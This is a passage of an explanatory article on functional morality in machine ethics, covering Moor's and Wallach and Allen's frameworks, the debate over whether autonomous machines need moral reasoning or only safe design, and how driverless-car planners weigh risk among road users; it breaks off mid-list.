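# Driverless cars, armed robots and care robots as a practical test of functional morality

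## What is functional morality, and how can machines in use test it?

Functional morality is a machine's capacity to assess and respond to moral challenges without being a moral agent in the full human sense. The Yale University ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen named the idea. Functional morality belongs to machine ethics, the field where philosophers and engineers study how computers and robots could take moral considerations into account when they act.

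Software has been making choices about people for a long time. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, describe one that affected Allen. He had driven from Texas to California, and near the coast his credit card stopped working at a petrol pump. The card company's computer had flagged his account as suspicious because it registered a purchase almost 2,000 miles from his home with no trail of spending in between. No employee was involved until Allen telephoned. Little was at stake, but Allen and his co-authors asked how people would feel if an automated system refused a relative a life-saving operation. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *Moral machines*, called the software that controlled autonomous systems at the time "ethically blind" because no explicit moral reasoning entered into its decisions.

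Driverless cars, weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves, and robots in nursing and care now act without a person approving each choice. We can therefore ask what functional morality means in real machines, and whether they need it.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

In this literature, an "agent" is anything that acts, including programs as well as people. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, sorted agents by how ethics enters into their actions. Writers still start from his list. Czyszczoń (2025), for example, reassessed its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

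The weakest kind is the ethical impact agent, whose actions have good or bad consequences whether or not anyone intended them. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), gives the example of a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Another example is the robot jockey in Qatar's camel races, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders. The effects of such a device can turn from good to bad while the device stays the same. Moor imagines a program that stores years as two digits, which has good effects until the end of 1999 and bad effects from then on.

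Implicit ethical agents are machines with ethical considerations built into their design, mostly as safety or security features. Aircraft have devices that warn pilots when the ground or another plane is too close. Cash machines check the balance, pay out the right amount and often limit daily withdrawals. The engineers did the moral reasoning in advance, and the device responds automatically.

An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about many kinds of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. In Moor's phrase, it acts *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it. His examples came from fiction, above all Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act: do not harm humans, obey them, and protect yourself. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something).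 Normal adult humans are the standard example. Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit agents, since full agency might never come and implicit agents were too modest a goal.

Moor (2007) conceded in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* that the difference between implicit and explicit agents "may in some cases be only a matter of degree", and that an explicit agent might merely behave as if it had principles.

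### Autonomy and ethical sensitivity

Moor sorted machines into ranked levels, while Wallach and Allen placed them along two axes. The first is autonomy, which means acting without a person directing or approving each step. This does not imply free will. A thermostat has a little autonomy because it can turn on a furnace by itself, as Yale Scientific explained in an article on Wallach's work. The second axis is ethical sensitivity, the degree to which a machine detects morally relevant features and changes its behaviour because of them.

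This map has three levels. Operational morality lies wholly in a device's design. Functional morality comes above it, and full moral agency, the moral capacity of a normal adult human, is at the top of both axes. In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) says that a machine's move from operational to functional morality depends largely on its surroundings. In a fairly closed environment with few options, designers may be able to foresee the situations and fix the right response to each. In an open environment they can't, so the machine itself has to detect what is ethically relevant and choose among its options accordingly.

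Four devices show that autonomy and ethical sensitivity can vary independently. A hammer has neither, and whether it drives a nail or injures someone depends on its user. A child safety lock has no autonomy either, but its designers built a moral concern into the mechanism, so it has a trace of ethical sensitivity and counts as operationally moral. An aircraft autopilot is highly autonomous but has little ethical sensitivity. MedEthEx, a program that advises on dilemmas in medical ethics, handles moral considerations but has almost no autonomy, since a person decides whether to follow its advice. Wallach and Allen place both the autopilot and MedEthEx under functional morality.

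### A low reading and a high reading

The autopilot is an odd example of functional morality. Moor (2006) had listed autopilots, along with cash machines, as implicit ethical agents. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, treats it as debatable whether an autopilot is an agent at all. The definition of functional morality includes autopilots because, as the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn points out, a capacity to assess and respond to moral challenges does not obviously require agency, so a machine could have functional morality without being any sort of moral agent. Anyone who wants to build an artificial moral agent, a machine that makes moral decisions and acts on them, therefore has to specify what it needs beyond functional morality.

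The definition allows two readings. On the low reading, a machine responds to a moral challenge if it copes well with a situation where people's interests are at stake, whatever goes on inside it. An autopilot that brings two hundred passengers through a storm qualifies, although its program processes only quantities such as altitude, airspeed and bank angle. On the high reading, the machine must recognise moral features as such. It must represent considerations such as the passengers' safety or a patient's refusal and count them for or against an action, so the autopilot does not qualify.

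Wallach and Allen mostly support the high reading. *Moral Machines*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes a passage of their book that describes moral agents as monitoring their behaviour "in light of the harms their actions may cause". In the 2010 interview, Allen said that functional morality needs both autonomy and ethical sensitivity, and that few projects had worked on giving machines that sensitivity. By that standard, neither the autopilot, which lacks sensitivity, nor MedEthEx, which lacks autonomy, has functional morality. Wallach, in a talk for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, equated functional morality with explicit moral decision-making. When Google was trying out its self-driving cars in Nevada, decades after autopilots began flying, he still told Yale Scientific that the most advanced machines of the day had only operational morality.

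Still, the low reading has some basis, because Allen and his co-author themselves put the autopilot on the map, and Allen said in the same interview that they had not intended hard and fast distinctions. Other writers take a position between the two readings. *Responsible Autonomy* (2017) defines functional morality as sensitivity to ethically relevant features, based on hard-wired ethical rules. That is more than an autopilot has, but much less than the ability to work out a reasonable answer to a new conflict.

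On the low reading, almost any well-made automatic device that people's safety depends on is functionally moral, so the term adds little to "well designed". The high reading separates machines more usefully, but it depends on what happens inside the software, which outsiders can rarely inspect. Much of the later disagreement comes from writers using different readings. One writer can hold that driverless cars already have functional morality and another that no machine on the road has it, and both may be describing the same program correctly.

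### Four questions to put to a machine

Engineers and lawyers use three terms, borrowed from the military, to describe how much control a person has over a machine. A person is *in the loop* if the machine waits for approval of each action, *on the loop* if they supervise it and can intervene, and *out of the loop* if they can do neither. All three can apply to the same device at different times. Someone who steers a robot vacuum cleaner by remote control is in the loop. If she lets it run but watches it and can press the stop button, she is on the loop. If she then leaves for work and has no way to reach it, she is out of the loop.

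Moor proposed judging robots empirically, one kind of decision at a time, either by comparing their decisions with people's or by asking the robots for justifications. He preferred justifications, because people disagree so much about ethics. Asking for justifications works badly for a machine that steers or brakes but cannot explain itself. The following four questions are this reference's own, not Moor's or Wallach and Allen's. They concern what a machine's software represents and what the machine does.

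1. Does the machine choose, with no person approving each choice, between options that affect people's interests differently?
2. Does it represent the morally relevant feature as such, or only as a technical parameter?
3. Does its choice change with that feature, even in cases its designers did not list?
4. Would ordinary safety engineering have done as well?

"Choose" in question 1 means only that the software selects one of several options. The question excludes advisory systems such as MedEthEx and choices in which nobody has a stake. A robot makes a moral choice when it selects between passing close to a man on crutches and waiting for him, but not when it selects which side of a table leg to pass.

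A thermostat illustrates question 2. It may keep a frail old woman alive through a cold night, but it registers only the temperature, not her health. When manufacturers keep their code secret, an outsider can still look for cases where the parameter and the moral feature require different actions, such as a night when she has a fever and needs the room cooler. If the machine follows the parameter in every such case, it probably represents nothing else.

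Question 3 goes back to Wallach and Allen's reason for wanting functional morality. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach wrote that engineers can anticipate every situation in simple applications and program the responses, but that a robot likely to meet circumstances they could not anticipate needs some method to evaluate its courses of action. Even a long list of forbidden acts does not provide such a method.

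The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argued in an online exchange about Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines* that a machine need not pass question 2 to pass question 3. In his view, people want a machine to pick the option that best fits a new and complicated situation, as a wise person would. To do so, it need not follow moral principles or even have the concept of a fitting response. He thought that a network that learns from past cases, much as children do, might manage it. Such a machine would pass question 3, but it would be unclear whether it passed question 2. The reverse is also possible. A program might contain an explicit entry for "patient refuses" but apply it only to the five medicines its designers had thought of.

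Allen agreed with more of this than Dancy expected. He treated principles as rules of thumb, which point to features that mattered in one case and might matter in the next. Question 3 should therefore be read as allowing that the same moral feature can affect a machine's choices differently in different cases. A care robot should probably accept a patient's refusal of pudding, but it should call the nurse if the patient refuses insulin.

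Question 4 shifts the comparison to other ways of preventing the same harm. In the trolley problem, which philosophers have debated for decades, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The review of Wallach and Allen's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that a lift is also a driverless vehicle, but nobody worries about its trolley problems because the enclosed shaft keeps people out of its path. However, the line between a safety feature and a moral capacity can be hard to draw. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* presents moral sensitivity in limited contexts as an extension of the engineer's ordinary concern with safe control.

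On the low reading, a machine has functional morality if it passes question 1 and does its work well. The high reading also requires a yes to questions 2 and 3, though a yes to question 3 would satisfy Dancy. Question 4 is independent of both readings, since a machine might have a real moral capacity that a cheap guard rail would have made unnecessary.

### A vacuum cleaner and a ladybird

Misselhorn's example of a very small moral problem is a robot vacuum cleaner with a ladybird in its path. The robot could suck the insect up, steer round it or chase it away. The person using an ordinary vacuum cleaner would decide, but the robot cleans while its owner is out, so nobody approves what it does.

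The answer to half of question 1 is therefore yes. The other half is harder to answer because the question is about people's interests, and a ladybird is not a person. The case counts only if we extend the question to animals or if the owner would mind finding dead ladybirds in the robot. Misselhorn takes the first approach, starting from the view that it is wrong to kill or harm animals without a reason.

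An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner fails question 2 because its sensors are made to detect things like walls and stairs, and at most register a ladybird as a crumb. Developers have tried to fit a prototype with an ethics module that takes animals' lives into account. Suppose the engineers of another robot took a crude approach and added a colour sensor and a rule to stop at any small red patch. The robot would spare ladybirds, but it would also stop for red beads and suck up a brown spider. It would still fail question 2, because the rule responds to a colour that ladybirds happen to have.

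Suppose instead that the engineers train an image classifier to pick out live animals, and make the route planner treat a live animal as a reason to go round. The program now represents the morally relevant feature. To test question 3, one would put things on the floor that nobody had in mind during development, such as a newt from the garden or a dead ladybird. A robot that goes round the newt and cleans up the ladybird has done well. Misselhorn also asks about the spider, where the answer is less clear because some owners want spiders gone and would call that a reason. A robot that steers round every animal registers the feature but doesn't weigh it against other reasons.

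On question 4, a grille over the intake, with gaps too narrow for a ladybird, would save the insect without a camera or classifier, but it would leave a few large crumbs on the carpet. If the only aim is to save ladybirds, the grille is the better design. However, it cannot let a dead beetle through while keeping a live one out, so a household that cares about that difference would need the classifier.

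## Do machines that act on their own need moral judgement, or only safe design?

An engineer can save a ladybird from a robot vacuum cleaner with a grille or with a classifier. Wallach and Allen thought that for many machines nothing like the grille would be enough, and that work on the alternative could not wait. TerminalAwareness, in *Machine Ethics*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, quotes their view that "it is already necessary to start building a kind of functional morality", even if full moral agency is a long way off. Their argument from urgency runs roughly as follows:

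1. Machines already act with little supervision in places where they can hurt people.
2. Their designers cannot foresee every situation that the machines will meet.
3. A machine that meets an unforeseen situation, with nobody at hand to decide, will act acceptably only if it can assess the morally relevant features itself.
4. Therefore some machines need a capacity to assess moral features, which is functional morality.

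The argument needs premise 3 to get from premise 2 to the conclusion, because a machine can also deal with unforeseen situations by stopping, calling a person, or staying in places where such situations are rare. Most of the dispute is about whether those measures are enough.

Premise 1 is less controversial. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) begin their case for the field with the ethical consequences of what machines do now and will do later. They mention South Korea, which had enlisted more than 30 companies and 1,000 scientists to put a robot in every home by 2010. The country missed that target by a wide margin, so plans of this kind are weak evidence. Sales figures are better evidence. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, the argument's main critics, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), cite industry figures showing that manufacturers sold 41,060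 professional service robots in 2015, a quarter more than the year before. They accept that robots will work in hospitals and armies, but deny that the robots need moral reasoning there.

### A report for the US Navy

The US Office of Naval Research funded an early application of the argument, *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Abney and Bekey, 2008). Lin, Abney and Bekey accept that operational morality is enough for robots in very limited settings, but give three reasons why many robots will need more. Robots are becoming more autonomous. They will meet conditions that nobody anticipated, because their surroundings are complex or because people use them for jobs they weren't designed for. The technology is also so complex that engineers cannot predict how a robot will respond to new inputs.

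A robot can surprise its makers because it meets a situation they did not foresee or because its own software behaves unpredictably. A moral capacity might help with unforeseen situations, but it is less clear that it would help with unpredictable software, since a moral module is more software whose responses engineers would also have to predict.

In one of the report's examples, a robot outside a suspected safe house estimates how many fighters are inside by combining sounds, camera images, temperature readings and aerial reconnaissance. The estimate is never certain. Lin and his co-authors ask whether such a robot should be able to refuse an order to fire a missile when its analysis indicates that the civilians in the house greatly outnumber the insurgents, a question that adding a guard or safety catch would not settle.

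Their practical advice was more modest than their argument. They preferred robots with limited moral abilities to "ethically blind" ones, but for the near future they wanted programmers to give robots the laws of war and the rules of engagement (a military's orders on when its forces may use force) in place of a full morality. They also wanted commanders to send a robot only into situations that suited its programming. Restricting where a robot goes reduces the unforeseen situations it will face, and critics of moral machines later recommended it too.

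The report is not independent support for Wallach and Allen. Lin and colleagues credit the two with many of the ideas in the report's discussion of programming morality, and the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group at California Polytechnic State University, which announced the report, lists both as consultants on the project.

### Is a moral setting enough to require moral reasoning?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, then at Delft University of Technology, examined machine ethicists' reasons for building artificial moral agents and rejected them all. They used the term for robots that reason morally without human input at the time, about more than safety and security. They wanted a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, but not on academic research.

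Two replies followed. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), eight machine ethicists and commentators discussed the reasons one by one and often disagreed with one another. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, defended moral machines for some purposes and contexts but not all.

Several machine ethicists had called moral machines inevitable because robots are bound to enter places where lives are at stake. The critics' central claim in reply is that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. A heart monitor in intensive care doesn't need to reflect on its actions. Staff train a therapy dog in a care home to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. The critics' main example is Corti, a program that analyses emergency calls. When the caller's breathing and speech suggest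 a heart attack, it alerts the operator, who still decides what to do.

They also criticise the roboticist Matthias Scheutz's broad definition, under which a situation is morally charged if a robot's action or inaction could harm someone. By that definition, factory robots would need moral reasoning, and so would every internet-connected fridge and kettle if leaked personal data count as harm.

Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster needs only to be safe. Alan Winfield, a roboticist and one of Poulsen's co-authors, goes further, agreeing that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable. When he wrote, the only ones were a few laboratory prototypes, so he thought the call to halt commercial development was premature.

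The defenders disagreed about Corti. Fabio Fossa objected that it only gives advice, so it shows little about machines that act alone. He thought that if people need moral judgement to do a task, automating the whole task gives the machine a moral role too. Engineers could make the machine freeze whenever a moral question came up, but few people would want a machine that kept freezing. Alejandro Rosas thought that even a Corti that acted on its own would not need moral reasoning. Once it recognised heart attacks as reliably as a person, it could send an ambulance under a simple rule, much as a cash machine pays out money.

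Rosas seems right as long as there is an ambulance for every caller. If two callers need the only ambulance, the software has to rank them, using either a ranking its designers fixed in advance or one it works out itself. Whether an automated dispatcher needs a moral capacity therefore depends on how many such conflicts its designers can settle beforehand, so the dispute returns to premise 2.

Misselhorn, by contrast, treats the "inevitable" need for moral machines as conditional. Using intelligent, autonomous machines in a field may create a need for moral capacities, but people can still decide not to use them there. That choice therefore needs a moral defence in each field. Poulsen defends using the machines in healthcare by pointing to the worldwide shortage of carers. The shortage makes them useful, but it doesn't rule out recruiting more carers instead.

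### Preventing harm, and what safety leaves out

Scheutz and others argued that robots need moral competence to avoid hurting people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that engineers have always dealt with dangerous devices in other ways. Lawnmowers have guards over their blades, lift doors have sensors, and chainsaws are kept out of nurseries. If the aim is to prevent harm, they say, "safe" is the right word, and calling a robot "moral" wrongly encourages people to believe that it cares about them.

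They also insist that ethics covers more than safety, including rights, freedoms and rival ideas of a good life. Anyone who calls a machine moral should therefore be able to say what moral quality it has besides safety.

Formosa and Ryan try to answer that demand with examples. A safe robot will not push anyone into a river, but it will not pull anyone out either. A robot nurse with too little medicine for its patients has to put one patient's safety ahead of another's. A more capable robot would still face some choices like this, though fewer. A robot built purely for safety might also press a patient to take medicine that she has decided to refuse.

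Misselhorn, too, treats safety as one value among several that can conflict. In the care of old people, pursuing safety alone would mean avoiding health risks even when this overrides a person's right to make her own decisions. Fossa imagines a patient who is very weak from illness, but whose judgement is unaffected, deciding to stop eating and let herself die. Her care robot goes on feeding her, gently and without injuring her. The robot has done nothing unsafe, but many people would say that it has wronged her.

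These examples show that designers have to think about more than safety, but not yet that the machine itself has to weigh moral considerations. A manufacturer could program the feeding robot to stop and call a nurse whenever a patient refuses. Rosas describes the healthcare robots of his day as implicit ethical agents of this kind. Such a rule works poorly when the patient is confused, or turns away only because the soup is too hot, or when no nurse comes. If those cases are rare, safe design plus a few well-chosen rules may be enough.

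Poulsen proposes a compromise in which safety always comes first and moral choices happen within its limits. He describes a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering and speed, because independence matters to her. If she is about to hit someone, the wheelchair locks her out of the controls and drives itself again. The compromise works well here because preventing a collision is a good reason to overrule the user, but it works less well for Fossa's patient, who objects to permanently ranking physical safety above autonomy.

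### Can designers restrict the setting instead?

The critics also respond to the argument from complexity, which holds that designers cannot predict what sophisticated robots will do in new situations. They propose restricting the setting in which a robot operates. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, cannot predict its next move, but this endangers nobody because the program only plays Go. Robbins later developed this idea under the name "envelopment". A dishwasher washes dishes inside a box, which avoids the risk of a humanoid robot hitting someone while washing up. The equivalent for driverless cars would be zones that have special signs and markings and exclude pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers.

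Formosa and Ryan object that human drivers, whom they expect to be more dangerous than the machines, would still endanger people outside the zones. Cars inside the zones would also still face unexpected events, such as another car breaking down in front of them or an animal getting through a fence. How well a restriction works depends on what the machine is for. Confinement doesn't make a dishwasher less useful, but a taxi that cannot go where people live loses most of its use.

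In Poulsen and colleagues' paper, Winfield rejects the argument from complexity for another reason. He argues that all robots behave somewhat unpredictably because the world is unpredictable, so he doesn't see this as a particular reason to build moral machines. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson are more hopeful. They let a program learn an ethical principle from cases on which ethicists agree, and then make that principle govern everything the robot does. They report that in their own projects the principle also led to ethical behaviour in situations they had not anticipated. This lends some support to the idea that a moral capacity can handle unforeseen situations, though far fewer of these arise in a research project than on a street.

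### Trust, misuse and better judgement

Some machine ethicists expect people to trust robots more if the robots have moral competence. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether the public is supposed to trust the algorithm, its designer or the development process. They also find it inconsistent to call for moral machines because robots are unpredictable and then expect people to trust those machines.

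Winfield shares their doubt and notes that nobody had run the field trials that could settle it. He thinks explanations matter more, and that an old woman should be able to ask her robot why it did something or what it would do if she fell. Formosa and Ryan concede that a moral capacity can make a machine harder to predict. A simple bomb explodes when someone drops it, but a weapon with ethical constraints might not explode if it detects a child. They conclude that trust does not count for or against moral machines in general.

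Preventing misuse is difficult because it is not always clear what counts as misuse. In one of the critics' examples, a woman has had a few drinks at home when her partner turns violent. She runs to her car, but its breathalyser detects the alcohol and the engine will not start. Formosa and Ryan think this shows the weakness of a device that cannot consider her reasons. Poulsen, by contrast, would never let a breathalyser make moral decisions, because its purpose is safety and it could do serious harm whichever way it decided.

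The critics also ask whether a robot should fetch an elderly person a fourth glass of wine. Erica Neely, another of the eight, says that it depends on the robot's purpose. If the robot merely extends its owner's reach, as a grabbing stick does, it should bring the wine. If the person agreed to have it look after her health, it should probably refuse, though perhaps not when she is dying and comfort matters most. The Andersons would let the person's doctor set a limit beyond which the robot contacts the doctor. Each answer is sensible for the person its author has in mind, but a robot in one nursing home might serve all these people. Their differing needs are a better argument for giving robots moral capacities than preventing misuse, which Neely calls a bad reason to build them.

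Moral software can also create new ways to misuse a robot. Winfield and a colleague turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than one line of its code.

Some go further and argue that machines could reason about morality better than people because they are impartial and never tire. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made this case for military robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that "better" assumes a known moral standard, that good judgement may require emotions, and that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them.

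Formosa and Ryan reply that a machine can improve on people without access to moral truth. In the split second before a crash, a driver acts on instinct, while a car's computer may have time to take moral considerations into account. But having time doesn't ensure that the computer has good considerations to use. Rosas thinks that human rights and democratic law already provide a minimal standard. On deskilling, Poulsen recalls Socrates' warning that writing would ruin people's memories, and says nobody has ever shown this to be true. Formosa and Ryan take the danger of deskilling more seriously, especially in care work.

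The defenders disagree about what to do when there is no agreed standard. The Andersons would not let machines act on their own in any field where people have not reached a consensus on the right behaviour, so an unresolved dispute over whom a driverless car should hit might keep it off the road. Formosa and Ryan do not think moral disagreement is a reason to hold back driverless cars, because the cars could save thousands of lives a year.

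The last reason for building moral machines is that doing so would teach people about morality. The critics doubt this, since emotion, circumstance and evolution shape human morality more than ethical theory does. Formosa and Ryan point to MedEthEx, a medical ethics program whose makers say they used it to extract from experts' judgements a principle that nobody had stated before. Even if they are right, this is a reason to build laboratory prototypes and does not support the argument from urgency.

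### What evidence would settle the argument?

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical. Premise 1 depends on how much machines do without approval and on whether their supervisors can intervene in practice. A person who is officially on the loop but has half a second to react supervises very little. Premise 2 depends on where harm comes from. If investigators find that it comes mostly from situations the designers foresaw but handled badly, such as when sensors miss a pedestrian in the dark, the remedy is better engineering.

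Premise 3 is partly empirical and partly moral. Observation can show whether a rule to stop, a call to a human operator or a restricted area would have prevented a harm, and what drawbacks it would have had. How to weigh a patient's right to refuse treatment against her health is a moral question that observation cannot answer.

Crash and incident records for driverless cars would support premise 3 if they contained many cases in which a car detected everyone correctly, followed its rules and still did something a considerate driver would not have done. They would count against it if they showed that better sensors and earlier braking would have prevented nearly all the harm.

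For armed robots, the relevant cases are attacks in which the weapon correctly identified the type of target, but a soldier on the spot would have held fire because the fighters were surrendering or civilians had just arrived. If commanders could have avoided almost all of these attacks by limiting where and when they used the weapon, the weapon would not have needed moral judgement.

In hospitals and care homes, researchers could compare two versions of the same robot. One would stop and call a nurse whenever a patient refused, while the other would weigh the refusal against the danger to the patient's health. If patients and nurses fared as well with the simpler version, premise 3 would fail for that kind of work. If the simpler version left patients waiting for nurses who were too busy to come, or annoyed the staff so much that they switched it off, the case for a moral capacity would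 be stronger.

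## How does a driverless car decide who bears a risk?

A driverless car distributes risk among people whenever it chooses a path. If it moves left to give a cyclist more room, it also moves closer to oncoming traffic. If it slows for someone who might step off the kerb, its passengers arrive later and the driver behind has to brake. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2018) argued that everyday situations like these deserve more attention than the rare crash in which the car has to hit somebody.

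The trajectory planner, the part of the software that picks the car's path and speed for the next few seconds, makes these choices.

### From sensors to steering

In the traditional design, separate pieces of software work one after another:

1. Cameras, radar and laser scanners measure what is around the car.
2. A classifier sorts the objects into types, such as car, cyclist and pedestrian.
3. A prediction module estimates where each of them will be over the next few seconds. It produces a spread of possible positions, since a cyclist may ride straight on or swerve round a pothole.
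4. The trajectory planner generates candidate paths that differ in speed and in position across the road.
5. It scores each candidate with a cost function, a formula that adds up penalties for such things as risk, delay and hard braking.
6. The car starts along the path with the lowest score, and a fraction of a second later the process begins again.

Some planners calculate the best path directly instead of comparing a list of candidate paths. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company owned by Daimler Truck. The planner calculates a path for the next three seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. It recalculates the path ten times a second, typically taking 28 milliseconds each time.

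Mistakes in the early steps affect all the later ones. If the classifier labels a cyclist as a road sign, the planner will treat her as stationary. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) pointed out that classifiers are never completely accurate and may miss details such as a person's posture. They doubted that elaborate injury calculations were much use when the classification was uncertain.

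### Costs and constraints

Gerdes and Thornton, engineers at Stanford University, connected the mathematics of control with moral philosophy. Their simplest cost function adds up the squared distances between the car's path and the desired path. A second version also adds up the changes in steering angle and gives each of the two terms a weight. A higher weight on steering makes the car turn more gently but follow the desired path less closely. Engineers can use the same method to weigh a pedestrian's risk against a passenger's time.

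Cost functions can be compared to consequentialism, the view that an action is right or wrong because of its outcomes. An engineer can also write a constraint, which rules out a path whatever its advantages, much as a moral duty would. But constraints can conflict, leaving no path that satisfies them all. Engineers therefore often use soft constraints. The software treats these as absolute unless it finds no solution, and then replaces them with very high costs. The relative size of those costs determines which constraint the car violates first.

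Gerdes and Thornton proposed that a car facing a collision should avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists above all, then other vehicles, then objects. It would need to know only what kind of thing is in front of it, and would not estimate injuries. They accepted that this could sometimes produce a worse result overall, for example when the car wrecks expensive property to spare a pedestrian a bruise. They also avoided injury estimates because a car that minimised injury might steer towards a motorcyclist with a helmet, who is more likely to survive than one without, and so penalise people for protecting themselves.

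### How much room should a cyclist get?

Suppose a car is about to overtake a cyclist and can take two paths. Path A stays in the lane and passes close to her, while path B moves partly into the oncoming lane. A harm unit is a fixed amount of expected injury. Per 100,000 passes, path A exposes the cyclist to 1.2 units and the car's occupants to 0.1, while path B exposes the cyclist to 0.6 and the occupants to 0.8. For simplicity, the occupants count as one person.

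| Formula | Path A | Path B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total risk | 1.3 | 1.4 | A |
| Lowest risk for the worst-off person | 1.2 | 0.8 | B |
| Smallest difference between the two | 1.1 | 0.2 | B |
| Lowest risk for the occupants | 0.1 | 0.8 | A |

All four formulas use the same sensor data and the same predictions, yet they disagree about the path. An engineer who chooses one of them makes a moral choice, even if she chooses it because it is the easiest to compute. The table also shows that a car which minimises total risk and a car which protects only its own passengers can behave identically, so a bystander who sees the car take path A cannot tell which kind it is. (The example leaves out oncoming drivers. Path B endangers them as well, and counting them would raise its total.)

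### How fast should the car pass a parked van?

A child could step out from behind a parked van, where the car's sensors cannot detect them. If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h once the brakes are on, but only 5 metres from 30 km/h. Slowing down delays the passengers by a second or two. There is usually no child, so the planner has to weigh a small but certain delay against a very small chance of a terrible injury. The weights in its cost function determine how much delay it accepts to reduce that chance.

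In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Thornton, Lewis and colleagues worked on a similar case, a pedestrian crossing that the car cannot fully see. Their software continually estimates how likely it is that someone is crossing, and chooses the acceleration with the best expected result given that estimate. They tested it on a real car on a closed course. Thornton (2018) carried out a second round of design work in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*. The software is more flexible than a fixed speed limit beside parked vehicles, but somebody still has to decide how much a pedestrian's safety counts against the passengers' time.

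### May the car cross a solid line?

Giving a cyclist enough space may require the car to break a traffic rule. In a simulation by Gerdes and Thornton, an obstacle blocked the car's lane. When the software treated the lane markings as absolute constraints, the car stopped and stayed there, which made the obstruction longer for traffic behind it. When the software treated them as soft constraints, the car went round the obstacle, using the other lane if it was clear, or the shoulder.

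They concluded that collision avoidance should be a constraint but that most traffic law should be a cost, because human drivers treat it that way. Drivers roll through stop signs and cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked vehicle. Google's first self-driving cars had trouble at four-way junctions because they waited for other drivers to stop completely. Google also programmed its cars to exceed the speed limit where that was safer.

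Engineers can instead write exceptions into the rule. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of such methods, describes a rule against crossing a solid line with an exception for cautiously passing a stalled vehicle. This has an advantage over penalizing violations, because the software can check whether a particular violation was justified. But the car can use only the exceptions its designers thought of, so an exception for stalled vehicles does not help with a slow cyclist or a fallen branch.

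Specialists seem fairly relaxed about breaking the rule against crossing a double yellow line to overtake a cyclist. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles and showed them a video of a car behind a cyclist on such a road. The opposite lane was empty, and the passenger had an important meeting. Only one expert, who worked on the legal side, said that the car should stay behind. Several others wanted it to overtake, partly because a car that follows closely for a long time makes a cyclist nervous. All but one of the 18 worked in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain, and most were academics, so their answers are weak evidence of what the public or the police would accept.

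Turning such opinions into numbers is harder. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) scored four paths for a car behind a cyclist from the standpoint of a policymaker who wants cars to keep to their lane, a driver in a hurry, and the cyclist. When all three were weighted equally, the overtaking path that left the cyclist the least room scored best, and staying behind scored worst. Small changes in the weights also made the preferred path switch abruptly. Anyone who sets the weights therefore has to check how the car behaves with them, because even weights that seem fair can lead to unreasonable behaviour.

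### A planner built on the ethics of risk

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) built the leading early planner that distributes risk by explicit moral principles. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) released the code and gave the formulas in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023.

The planner first generates many candidate paths and works out, for each path, a risk for every road user. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other people will go. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the chance of a serious injury, which the researchers estimated from American crash records with the formula

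H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − k))

where Δv is how much the collision changes a person's speed, k depends on which part of the vehicle is hit, and c₀ and c₁ are constants fitted to the data. To get Δv, the planner multiplies the speed at which the two parties collide by the other party's share of their combined mass. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who is riding at 15 km/h and weighs 100 kilograms with her bicycle. Her speed changes by about 33 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The planner also uses a separate formula for people without a vehicle around them, so the same change in speed can mean more harm to a cyclist than to a driver. It deliberately ignores age, sex and damage to property.

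Collision probability and harm change from moment to moment along a path, so the planner takes the highest value of their product as a person's risk. It then applies the first of five principles, a *maximum acceptable risk*. The planner allows a path above this limit only if no path stays within it. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit, the car stays behind her, however long that takes. To compare acceptable paths, the planner adds up penalties for risk, discomfort and slow progress. If no acceptable path exists, it considers only risk.

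The other four principles make up the risk cost:

risk cost = b × Bayes + e × equality + m × maximin − b × responsibility

- **Bayes** is the average risk over all road users. Minimising it is the same as minimising total risk.
- **Equality** is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
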